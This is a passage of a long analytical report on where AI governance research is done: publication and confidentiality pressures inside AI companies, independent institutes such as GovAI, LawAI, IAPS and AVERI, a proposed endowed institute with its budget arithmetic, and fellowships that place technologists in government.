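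These measurements also make the case for working inside AI companies stronger than it was when Brundage left. He thought then that the gap between companies' internal and public models was fairly small, and that public information was enough to justify urgent policy. If companies increasingly use AI to build AI, some of the most important evidence will come from their internal operations.

Anthropic also promises that the institute will shape the company's decisions. Its examples are the release of data on how people use Claude at work and analyses of cyber threats that fed into Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure important software. The institute's findings are meant to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, which gives its researchers an audience beyond the executives responsible for sales. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,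 leads the institute, and it is too new to know how the company will respond when following its advice would cost it money.

Older teams have had such conflicts. Managers can refuse to approve a paper, and contracts can forbid staff to discuss what they know. A reorganisation can end a project that nobody objected to. A company can also prefer findings that help it sell products or influence legislation. These pressures often occur together but have different remedies.

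### Review before publication

AI companies normally require employees to get approval before they publish. The best-known dispute over this concerns Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) with two linguists at the University of Washington. The paper warned that very large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from the internet and produce fluent text that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Google already used language models in its search engine.

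That November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

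Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks' notice. He also said they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

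Google refused to let "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appear under its employees' names, but people dispute whether it objected to the paper's quality or its message. A peer-reviewed conference accepted the paper, which makes the quality objection less convincing, though the paper could still have missed relevant work. It appeared in March 2021 because two of its authors worked at a university and Timnit Gebru no longer worked for Google. If every author had been a Google employee who wanted to keep the job, the public would probably never have seen it.

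Reuters found a broader pattern that December. Google had added an extra review for sensitive topics that year, and a manager had told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". This kind of editing is harder to detect than a refusal to allow publication, because the paper still appears and readers do not know what the draft said.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had tightened its review of research before publication and was delaying some commercially valuable work by six months. Some researchers said it had become difficult to publish results that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses. The report covered AI research in general, so it is only indirect evidence about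 how DeepMind treats governance papers.

Brundage's complaint about OpenAI is milder. He thinks companies may reasonably impose some limits, and he helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy. But the company had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its papers from different angles, that he could no longer publish on all the topics he thought important. On this account, research can be restricted without anyone wanting to suppress a finding. Lawyers, communications staff and product managers can each raise a sensible objection, and a researcher with limited time will eventually choose a topic that causes less trouble.

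### Confidentiality

Confidentiality restricts even employees who never write a paper, and it can continue after they leave the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused that spring, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

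Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not enforce the agreements and they could keep their shares. The threat could still have kept employees from speaking before then, since they could not know the company would later drop it.

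Some secrecy is necessary, even if a researcher distrusts the company. A report on how a model helps to design a pathogen could help someone do it, and customers expect companies to keep their conversations private. A California law in force since January 2026 is meant to protect warnings without ending this secrecy. It forbids large AI developers from punishing employees who are responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. But the law's definition of catastrophe doesn't cover an economist's finding that a product is displacing young workers, and the economist would still need permission to publish the evidence.

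### Reorganisation

When Brundage left OpenAI, the company broke up his AGI Readiness team. The team had advised on preparing OpenAI and the world for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage also helped hand over some projects to the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI had created a month earlier under Joshua Achiam.

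Fortune (2024) presented this as a further sign that OpenAI's attitude to safety was changing. It reported that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August, and that employees were given nine days to test the safety of a major model, GPT-4o, before launch. In a statement to CNBC, carried by NBC DFW, OpenAI said it fully supported Brundage's decision to do independent research and expected to learn from it. Brundage praised the company's growing investment in safety culture, but also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. He did not say in his account that OpenAI broke up the team to silence it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him on policy, resigned the following month and cited the end of the team as one of her reasons.

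OpenAI also disbanded the Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. (Its writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) Achiam stayed at the company as "chief futurist". Projects that had moved from Brundage's team to Achiam's therefore lost their second team in less than a year and a half.

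In July OpenAI started another small group, called Strategic Futures, to shape its policy on frontier AI. Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, leads it. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government. In *That Untravell'd World*, Ball lists catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself and the effects on jobs among the group's subjects. Much of this overlaps with Brundage's old agenda, so OpenAI is evidently still interested in the questions, though it has repeatedly changed who works on them.

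Fast-growing companies reorganise often, and people who move to a product team may take useful ideas with them. But a project that takes years and depends on contacts in several governments needs a manager who will still want the results when it ends. A company can provide that continuity. Dafoe has led governance work at DeepMind for about five years, although the work has gone by several names. At Anthropic, reorganisation seems to have strengthened the work, because the new institute kept its three teams and planned to expand them.

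### Findings that conflict with business or lobbying

A company can steer researchers towards convenient questions even if it approves their papers and keeps them in their jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025 after becoming frustrated with limits on publication. In a farewell message, he described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarised reporting by Wired. At least one other team member had left. The sources were anonymous, and the summary does not identify a finished study that OpenAI withheld.

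OpenAI's economists have since published at least one finding that is not obviously good for business. In 2026 they estimated that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, as National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* reported. Among other factors, they considered how much demand for a product would grow if AI made it cheaper. Cheaper software, for example, might increase the need for software engineers, while a company needs only one chief executive however cheap the work becomes.

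This study is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI suppresses all bad news about jobs. It cannot show whether Cunningham's complaint was justified, because it came out after he had left and after the press had reported the dispute. The company may have become more open, or it may always have allowed this kind of work and blocked something else.

The accompanying report also shows how closely research and advocacy can mix. In it, OpenAI warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact", which is a fair scientific caution. It then describes its role as sharing data, promoting its policy ideas and releasing more advanced models that are easier to use. A university economist might agree with all of this but would not be trying to sell the models.

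Strategic Futures has a similar difficulty. The Revolving Door Project's critical profile, *Dean Ball*, quotes a passage from Ball saying that it reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer and covers both proposed legislation and the company's internal governance. The same people may therefore advise on which limits OpenAI should accept and which laws it should support. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) connected Ball's appointment with the company's preparations to go public, when investors would care a great deal about future regulation.

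The team has some protection, at least formally. Posts on its blog express their authors' views, not the company's. Ball (2026) writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that no single company or small group of companies should control the economy, a principle that could one day count against OpenAI. But a company risks very little by stating general principles, so a better test would be whether the team publishes a specific proposal that would reduce OpenAI's revenue or delay a model.

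Anthropic put its lobbying in a different department from the institute. On the day it announced the institute, it also expanded its Public Policy team, giving the team its own head and responsibility for the company's positions on matters such as export controls. This separation makes it less likely that a lobbyist will edit a research paper, but everyone in both departments still has a financial interest in the company's success.

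Restructuring a company also cannot remove the bias that comes from working with people every day. Brundage tried to be impartial and was sure he had sometimes failed. He also found that people often dismiss a company's warning about rapid progress as hype, even if it is correct. This helps explain why he thinks policy research benefits from independence more often than safety or security research does. Unlike an engineer who can fix a model's flaw from inside the company, someone who recommends a law has to persuade people who reasonably wonder who will profit from it.

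### What outsiders would need to see

In late 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 97 posts by the institute's three teams. The teams publish a lot, but outsiders can't tell whether the 97 posts are a fair sample of their research without knowing how many studies the company stopped or changed.

Medicine shows how much the missing studies can matter. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with a list of 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US regulator. The regulator judged 38 trials favourable to the drug, and 37 of these reached the journals. Of the other 36, only three appeared as clearly unfavourable, 11 appeared in a form that made them look favourable, and 22 did not appear. The researchers could work this out only because the regulator had the complete list.

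AI companies could keep a similar register. For each study, they would record the question, the date work began, and whether managers later approved, delayed, altered or refused it, and why. An outside auditor could hold the original drafts confidentially and report how often the managers' review had changed a conclusion. When a company disbanded a team, it would list which projects continued and who was responsible for them. It could also publish, perhaps after a year's delay, the recommendations from its governance researchers that executives had rejected. Companies could do all of this without revealing model weights or customer conversations.

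Companies already accept written limits of this kind when they work with outsiders. When three outside research groups studied some 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic agreed that it could object to their findings only on grounds of user privacy, information that would help people misuse its models, confidential information or accuracy. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's publication rules for the evaluators it admits. Either company could give its own staff a similar guarantee, but managers could interpret "confidential information" and "accuracy" broadly. Dean's complaint that Gebru's paper ignored recent research could have counted as a concern about accuracy, so employees would also need the right to have an outside referee decide such disputes.

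## The view that new independent institutes are needed

A university can refuse to make an appointment and a company can refuse to release a paper, so some governance researchers have concluded that they need institutes of their own, with separate legal status and a board that answers to no larger organisation. The director can hire from any field and spend a grant once the staff have checked its terms. The researchers can criticise a company, a government or a university without asking permission. AI Now, which studies the social effects of AI, has been independent since mid-2022 and refuses corporate money because it wants to hold the technology industry accountable.

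An institute's freedom depends on who controls its legal status, who sits on its board and who funds it. GovAI, which left Oxford in 2021, is a good case for examining all three.

### GovAI after Oxford

When GovAI left the university, it used a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives a project's donations and takes legal responsibility for it. The sponsor, Effective Ventures, also housed several projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. GovAI said it operated separately from them, but Effective Ventures' trustees had formal authority over it. GovAI's own advisory board could only make recommendations, which GovAI promised to follow.

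Both sides meant the sponsorship to be temporary. But GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation, so another charity's trustees probably had final authority over GovAI for about three years. The sponsorship let GovAI pay people and accept grants from the start, and there is no public sign that the trustees interfered with its research. Still, researchers who leave a university to get their own board may wait a long time for one.

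Dafoe's position was more delicate. According to GovAI's relaunch announcement, he led DeepMind's strategy and governance team while chairing GovAI's advisory board and collaborating on its research. GovAI asked anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to withdraw from the relevant decision, and anyone with a strong conflict not to give an opinion on it either. It also refused donations from for-profit organisations.

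These rules work for a single decision, such as whether to publish a criticism of Google's safety policy. They are less effective for the general choice of topics, especially since the director, Ben Garfinkel, had worked with Dafoe since the Yale group of 2016. The advisory board also included Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which had supplied most of GovAI's money. Neither Dafoe nor Cotra is on the present board, whose five members are Jeffrey Ding, Toby Ord, Helen Toner, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (who once managed FHI) and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

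GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. It ended the year with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30, and its research team grew from 11 to 17. In April it moved its main office from Oxford to London, and it planned to open another in Washington in 2026. Some of this growth replaced services that a university would have provided. Its annual report lists eleven new research scholars and eleven new operations staff, including an office manager, two hiring specialists and a general counsel. Unlike FHI, GovAI can recruit the administrators it needs. This is probably the clearest practical benefit of its independence.

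When it relaunched, GovAI said the flexibility of a non-profit would let it do more to develop the field. Besides its fellowships, it now runs a twelve-week part-time course in AI policy, which 16 people completed in 2025. It also lends researchers to Britain's technology department and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy.

Some of GovAI's research combines technical and political questions. In December 2025 Luca Righetti published a method for turning tests of an AI model's biological abilities into an estimate of risk. In his example, AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists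 and five skilled forecasters reviewed the report and reached similar middle estimates, though with wide uncertainty. The result depends on what the model can do and on how many people would want to use it for an attack.

GovAI has also criticised AI companies. Sophie Williams and colleagues raised several concerns about policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards when a competitor releases a riskier model. No company had to approve the paper. But GovAI advises AI companies on their safety policies, and some of its alumni go on to work for them. A researcher there may hesitate to offend a company that asks for her advice and might later hire her, even if nobody can stop her from publishing.

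### Law, policy and auditing

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) can hire from any field but has mostly hired lawyers. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $5.1 million that year, grew from 20 to 28 staff and produced more than 30 publications. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. LawAI's staff argued that the moratorium might violate the Byrd Rule, which limits what senators can put in such a bill, and briefed congressional aides before the vote. A law professor could have written the same analysis, but law reviews rarely publish quickly enough to inform a vote.

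LawAI also does slower work. Its researchers introduced the idea of law-following AI, meaning AI agents designed to refuse illegal actions, in the *Fordham Law Review*. Its director, Christoph Winter, is an assistant professor at Cambridge and advised the EU's AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose models. LawAI is writing a commentary on the EU's AI Act with Cambridge, and several other professors work with it as visiting fellows or affiliates. It therefore has many of the advantages of a law school without being part of one.

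The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) studies export controls, international agreements and AI agents, mainly for policymakers. Its *2025 Year in Review* reports ten new staff members, 29 fellows chosen from more than 5,600 applicants and over 40 media appearances. IAPS is not fully independent. According to IAPS, another think tank, Rethink Priorities, is its fiscal sponsor and runs its operations, and IAPS answers to Rethink Priorities' board. This arrangement is much like GovAI's early one, and it means IAPS does not have to hire its own accountants and lawyers.

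IAPS's budget is hard to establish because the money passes through its sponsor. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, an entry in an online database that is only partly verified, records a 2025 grant of $572,000, including matching funds, from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. That would pay for only a few researchers, so IAPS must have other donors.

Miles Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) after leaving OpenAI, and it launched publicly in January 2026. The institute wants outside auditors to check AI companies' claims about safety and security, much as accountants check their finances. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance and argue that audits should cover a company's internal use of AI and its safety decisions as well as its products. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former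 OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the highest level would be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

AVERI develops standards, builds tools and runs pilot audits with companies, but does not plan to become a commercial auditor. One of its researchers, Sean McGregor, has built BenchRisk, which assesses the quality of the tests that companies apply to their models. An auditor could use it on a company's private tests and report how good they are without revealing them. This work needs engineers, and Kahn notes that the few people who know both the technology and its governance often receive generous offers from the companies they would audit. AVERI wanted $13 million to pay 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. LawAI spent about $210,000 per staff member in 2025, based on its average headcount that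 year. AVERI's figure is a planned budget that may include computing and pilot projects, but the difference suggests that technical work costs much more than legal analysis.

Independence from AI companies is also a matter of degree. GovAI and IAPS refuse money from for-profit organisations. By contrast, Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists among AVERI's donors an insurer of AI systems, which would benefit from better audits, and several current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two other companies offered AVERI free use of their models. No donor provides most of AVERI's money, which limits what any one donor can demand. Dean Ball, one of AVERI's advisers at the launch, joined OpenAI six months later.

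The institutes are also not fully independent of one another. Robert Trager, who co-directs Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and has a post at GovAI, sits on LawAI's board with Jonas Freund of GovAI. Two other GovAI researchers helped write AVERI's main paper. Such links help small organisations share expertise, but they also make agreement among the four institutes weaker evidence for a policy than agreement among four unconnected groups.

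### What independence costs

The obvious drawback of independent institutes is insecure funding. When AVERI launched, it had raised $7.5 million, enough to employ its planned staff for about 14 months. GovAI is much larger but also depends on donations, and it cannot promise anyone a job for life if it does not know what its income will be in three years. A university can keep paying its tenured professors when a grant ends.

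An independent institute also cannot award degrees. Someone who does excellent work at IAPS for four years leaves with reports and references but no doctorate, and a political science department may not count either when hiring. Institutes can arrange university affiliations for their staff, but they then depend on the departments they wanted to avoid.

Finally, a new institute has to earn trust unless its founders bring a reputation with them. GovAI brought one from Oxford, and AVERI had Brundage's, which it reinforced by recruiting more than 30 co-authors for its first large paper. Unknown researchers would have to produce good work for years before officials called them. They might be tempted to seek press coverage instead, since that is quicker than earning the respect of specialists.

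### Fourteen scholars and an endowment

In March 2026 Scott Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposed an institute that would avoid the worst of this insecurity. Wallsten believes that AI governance lacks basic concepts like those RAND's strategists developed for nuclear weapons. He points out that even "AI safety" can mean making systems pursue the right goals, testing them for dangerous abilities, making products reliable or designing institutions to control them. He wants a small group of scholars to spend at least a decade working out which risks need governing and which policies work.

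He finds every existing kind of host unsuitable. Governments can change an institute's purpose, as the United States did in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute and redirected its work, less than two years after creating it. His second example, the renaming of Britain's institute, is weaker, since that institute kept a much larger budget and had tested at least 16 models before their release. Universities can close a centre, as Oxford closed FHI. Bodies funded by AI companies, such as the Partnership on AI, tend to publish what all their members can accept. Think tanks and university centres depend on short grants, often from a single donor, and tend to choose questions they can answer quickly.

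However, Wallsten's survey omits LawAI, IAPS and AVERI, and it refers in passing to "Oxford's GovAI", although GovAI had left the university almost five years earlier. He therefore did not examine several of the bodies most like the one he proposes before concluding that no existing body can do the work.

Wallsten's proposed institute would have ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and 20 to 30 visitors a year, each staying three to six months. The scholars would choose their own projects rather than work in managed teams. They would publish a yearly assessment of whether companies' safety policies change what the companies do, along with mathematical models of competition, scenarios for regulators and investigations of failures. Wallsten thinks they would not need access to the companies' AI models, because they would study incentives and institutions.

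The itemised budget comes to $11.62 million a year. Research would cost $4.8 million, including $3 million for the fourteen scholars and $1.5 million for visitors. Events and editing would cost $1.57 million, leadership and administration $2.45 million, and premises, travel, benefits and reserves $2.8 million. Senior scholars would cost $200,000 to $300,000 each, a sum that might attract an economist but would rarely draw a leading engineer away from an AI company. Besides the editors, the institute would pay one person to follow the policy calendar and make sure each paper reached the right official in time.

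Wallsten would put a new institute far from Washington and Brussels, so that its staff would not spend their time networking. The newer institutes have instead moved closer to policymakers. LawAI has lawyers in Washington and Cambridge, and GovAI has moved from a university town to a capital. The right location depends on the work. An aide facing a vote within days needs a lawyer who can visit beforehand, but a theory of competition between AI developers can be written anywhere. RAND did some of its best thinking in Santa Monica, but the Air Force was already funding it and had good reason to listen, whereas a new institute in a small town would have to find its own audience.

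### Would the endowment last?

Wallsten hopes that AI companies and foundations will give $250 million as a permanent endowment, which would produce about $12 million a year. Donors could not take the money back, sit on the board or veto research. If E is the endowment at the start of a year, r the return after inflation and S the year's spending in constant prices, the endowment at the end of the year is

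E × (1 + r) − S

The fund keeps its value only if r, the return after inflation, is at least S / E, which is 12 / 250, or 4.8%. With inflation of 2.5%, the investments would have to earn about 7.4% a year before inflation. Many American universities spend between 4% and 5% of their endowments each year, so the plan is not reckless, but it leaves little room for disappointing returns.

If the institute kept spending $12 million a year and earned 4% after inflation, the money would last about 46 years. At 3% it would last 33 years, and at 2% about 27. An institute that expected 3% and wanted to operate permanently would need $400 million, or more if salaries rose faster than other prices, as they often do for people with technical skills.

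Early losses would also strain the budget. If markets fell by 30% soon after the gift, the fund would drop to $175 million. Keeping to 4.8% would mean spending $8.4 million, a cut of $3.6 million, which is more than the combined pay of all fourteen scholars. The budget's annual reserve of $800,000 would cover less than a quarter of the shortfall. The trustees could instead keep spending $12 million and hope for a recovery, but that would take almost 7% of the fund each year. To protect the scholars, they would probably have to cut spending on visitors and events first, or ask the original donors for more money.

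Asking the donor for more money would weaken the independence the endowment was meant to provide. Wallsten cites as a model Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million it cannot reclaim into a trust, but it added another $150 million in 2022. A body that spends its capital may eventually need more money from its donor, however carefully the first agreement was drafted.

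The endowment would not remove all donor influence at the beginning either. Wallsten acknowledges that founders shape an institution most when they choose its first board and mandate. If OpenAI and Google provided most of the money, they would have a strong say in both unless someone else made the appointments. If they donated shares, the trustees should sell them quickly, because otherwise the institute would gain whenever the companies it studied did well.

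Oddly, Wallsten's detailed budget assumes no income from an endowment. He notes that even a $50 million endowment would cover only about a fifth of the costs, and suggests combining donations, government research grants and company membership fees instead. An institute funded this way would be easier to start, but it would have much of the insecurity that he criticises elsewhere.

### The Santa Fe Institute

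Wallsten models the structure on the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. George Cowan, Murray Gell-Mann and other scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory founded it in 1984 to study complex systems without dividing them between disciplines. A few researchers are based there, and many more visit while keeping their jobs elsewhere. Companies pay to hear about the work but have no say in what it covers. The institute has survived for four decades outside any university or government, so this form of organisation can evidently last.

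The visiting programme is the most useful part of the comparison. A tenured professor is unlikely to give up her post for an institute that might fail, but she may come for a semester and take the institute's ideas back to her department. Wallsten's institute would then not have to offer tenure to everyone it needs, although another employer, usually a university, would have to employ the visitors for the rest of the year.

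Wallsten considers policy work essential, but the Santa Fe Institute has "in general avoided becoming involved in matters of policy", according to its operating principles, which were written by the novelist Cormac McCarthy. That may have made it easier for the institute to stay independent. A theory of complex systems rarely costs companies money, but a yearly report on which AI developers break their safety promises could cause those developers to lose customers and face regulators.

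The institute's finances are also less encouraging than its age suggests. Its founders hoped for a $300 million endowment, but forty years later it runs on $9 million to $11 million a year and had deficits in 2022 and 2023. Wallsten reports this in an appendix, although in the main text he presents Santa Fe as proof that good early work can attract an endowment. Scientists as eminent as Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate, seem to have struggled to raise what the new institute would need.

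### Enlarging the institutes that exist

Wallsten devotes a section to why he might be wrong. One objection he considers is that society could adapt existing institutions. For example, Trager and others have proposed certifying countries' AI rules much as international bodies certify aviation safety, which may require no new theory of strategy. Wallsten replies that nobody yet understands AI competition well enough to know which institutions to copy. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not explain why a new organisation should do it.

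GovAI already spends slightly more in a year than Wallsten's proposed institute would. It has a board, an office, a general counsel and researchers from several disciplines, but it lacks a guarantee that ten of them can work on one hard problem until 2036. A donor could endow ten such long-term posts at GovAI or LawAI and avoid much of the cost of starting a new institute. Wallsten expects a new institute to spend $3 million to $5 million in its first year and to reach full size only in its fourth or fifth year. The five-year total would be $35 million to $47 million.

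The best argument for a new institute is that it would not inherit an existing one's habits. GovAI receives a growing number of requests from governments and companies, and any scholar there would feel pressure to help with the latest one. Its managers also know its existing donors' preferences well. A new institute could refuse requests for help from its first day. But a separate fund within GovAI, with its own rules and scholars who had no duty to advise anyone, might achieve nearly the same thing for less money.

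### One institute or several

Several institutes could study the same questions from different countries and disciplines, and each could find the others' mistakes. Wallsten agrees that this is appealing but thinks the field has too few good people to split between institutes. He argues that nuclear strategy came mainly from one institution and spread from there.

The history is more complicated, because Thomas Schelling, whose theory of bargaining Wallsten praises, spent most of his career as a university professor, and Bernard Brodie wrote his first work on deterrence at Yale, before he joined RAND. RAND gave such people a place to meet, and a good visiting programme could do the same without employing them all. Senior scholars are in short supply, though. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025, but very few applicants can have had the experience to lead a research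 programme.

A single institute is also riskier. If its director chose the wrong questions, a decade of the field's best-funded work would be misdirected. Two institutes with half the money each could make different choices, but with seven scholars apiece they might lack the mix of skills the subject needs. A sensible donor might start with one institute and hold back some of the money until it produced its first results.

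### A problem nobody has defined

The most serious objection is that the subject may be too vague for this kind of institute. Strategists in the 1950s knew what they wanted to prevent. AI has millions of users, many possible harms and large benefits, so its governance may develop piecemeal, as the internet's did, through technical standards, competition and ordinary laws. Wallsten warns that without a clear objective, intelligent people can produce excellent work on questions that do not matter. Yet he also wants the scholars to choose their own projects without a research director, which is the feature of his design most likely to cause trouble.

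He replies that an unnecessary institute would waste about $12 million a year, while the lack of a necessary one could cost far more. One could defend almost any research on a large risk this way, and the comparison ignores other uses of the money. For example, $250 million would fund all of GovAI's and LawAI's work at 2025 levels for more than 14 years. The argument would be stronger if he named two or three questions that these institutes cannot answer and a new one could. A good candidate from his list is whether partial monitoring of chips is enough to support a limited treaty, though researchers at RAND and Oxford are already working on it.

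Wallsten wants outsiders to review the institute, and wants it redesigned or abandoned if it has influenced no decision after five years. The rule is admirable, but it conflicts with an endowment that nobody can withdraw. Only the trustees could close the institute, and they would have $250 million in hand and a staff of 26 urging them to carry on. The founding documents would have to specify who makes the judgement, on what evidence, and where the remaining money would go.

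### Has anyone paid for it?

Wallsten's proposal has apparently not found a donor. Its web page still named none in October 2026, seven months after publication. Talks could be going on in private, and seven months is a short time to raise $250 million. AI companies may also see little reason to fund an institute that would report on their broken promises every year and that nobody could force to stop.

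Donors have been more willing to support institutes with a specific task. AVERI had raised more than half of its target by its launch, and GovAI secured enough funding to double its spending in a year. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed another such institute, which would accredit and fund the evaluators who test AI models, because companies still run the tests themselves or choose who does.

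## The view that people matter more than institutes

Few people who train in AI go on to work for a government. Of those who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2021, 65.4% took jobs in industry and 0.7% in government, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2023. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and nobody seems to count regularly how many technologists work for Congress now. TechCongress, a non-profit that has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, provides a partial figure. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff, about one for every fifteen members of Congress.

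In February 2025 President Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought people with graduate degrees into the federal government since 1977. That December his administration announced a US Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists, who would join agencies for two years. The administration was keen to shrink the civil service, so it would have been unlikely to do this if agencies already had enough engineers.

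Reuel and colleagues, who compared AI rules with the available tools in 2024, say governments need technical staff to judge which risks deserve attention, turn policies into criteria (such as which systems count as "high-risk") and check that developers comply. A think tank can help with the first two, but the regulator needs its own staff for enforcement.

Some people in the field conclude that new institutes are the wrong remedy. Legislatures, agencies and research groups already exist, but they lack staff who understand both the technology and the politics. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who helped start CSET, was recruiting for it in 2019 and met many people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that they were risky to hire, so it was often easier to hire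 policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technical people's salaries while a government office or think tank tries them out.

A fellowship of this kind removes most of the employer's risk, and it is quick. People who applied to Horizon in August 2026 will start work in 2027, whereas Wallsten expects his proposed institute to take four or five years to reach full size. It is also fairly cheap. At about $150,000 each for pay and benefits, the 35 fellows Horizon is training and placing in 2026 would cost a little over $5 million a year, less than half the budget of Wallsten's fourteen-scholar institute. The estimate excludes Horizon's own staff and the desks and supervision that the hosts provide.

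### From application to placement

TechCongress begins by removing names from applications. According to TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*, a technical panel then scores each applicant's motives, qualifications and ability to explain technical matters. Those who do well have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one, and TechCongress checks their references before making offers. New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* reported that more than 200 people applied in three weeks for the first class, and two got in. For January 2026 the programme sought up to 20 fellows, half for each party's offices, and placed 15.

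Not all TechCongress fellows are engineers. Khan explains in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that the programme initially looked for people with scientific or technical degrees or experience, but has since accepted journalists, economists and public health researchers, and now also recruits specialists in energy and the delivery of government benefits. Congress can use all of these skills, but a fellow who knows how to repair a benefits website may not be able to judge a test of an AI model's dangerous abilities. The number of fellows therefore overstates how much AI expertise Congress has gained.

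Both programmes then teach their recruits how government works. TechCongress runs an orientation on Capitol Hill, where fellows learn to plan a hearing and write a memo. Horizon gives about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, on who does what in Washington and how to write for policymakers. Fellows and possible hosts then interview one another, and Horizon pays a full salary once a placement begins. Some fellows spend a year at a think tank and a second in Congress or an agency.

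Horizon pays more, with 2027 salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits (Opportunity Desk, 2026). TechCongress will pay early-career fellows at an annual rate of $78,000 in 2027 (America's Future, 2026). In 2026 it paid $96,750 to senior fellows, who need at least eight years of work or postgraduate study. It also gives fellows up to $425 a month towards health insurance and $500 for office clothes.

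Fellows in Congress research issues, brief members, draft bills and prepare hearings, much as other staff do. TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits its fellows with helping to organise the Senate hearing at which Sam Altman of OpenAI testified and to draft a House report on technology monopolies. This is the programme's own claim, and "helping" could describe a large or small contribution. The host decides what a fellow works on, and it may not be AI. For example, one of Horizon's first fellows helped the health department run its programme of free COVID tests and masks.

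### Three months of research

GovAI's three-month seasonal fellowships prepare people for research and related jobs. GovAI runs them twice a year in London and also offers them in Washington. It chose its Washington fellows for summer 2026 through a written application, a test of abstract reasoning, a paid remote task, and then interviews and references (Opportunities for Youth, 2026). Applicants needed an existing right to work in the United States but no particular degree. The stipend was $21,000 for twelve weeks. In London, where GovAI can sponsor short visas, it was £12,000.

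Each fellow carries out a project with a mentor and attends seminars and workshops. London has a research track and an "applied" track for people who want other kinds of job. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists operations, communications, management and policy engagement among the roles most in demand. The usual argument for fellowships cites a shortage of people with technical knowledge of AI, which a job such as office manager doesn't require.

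IAPS runs a similar programme, in which each fellow designs a project with a mentor and a coordinator. Opportunities for Youth reports that past fellows have briefed senior officials, contributed to major reports and organised a conference for 200 people. In 2025 IAPS accepted about one applicant in 190.

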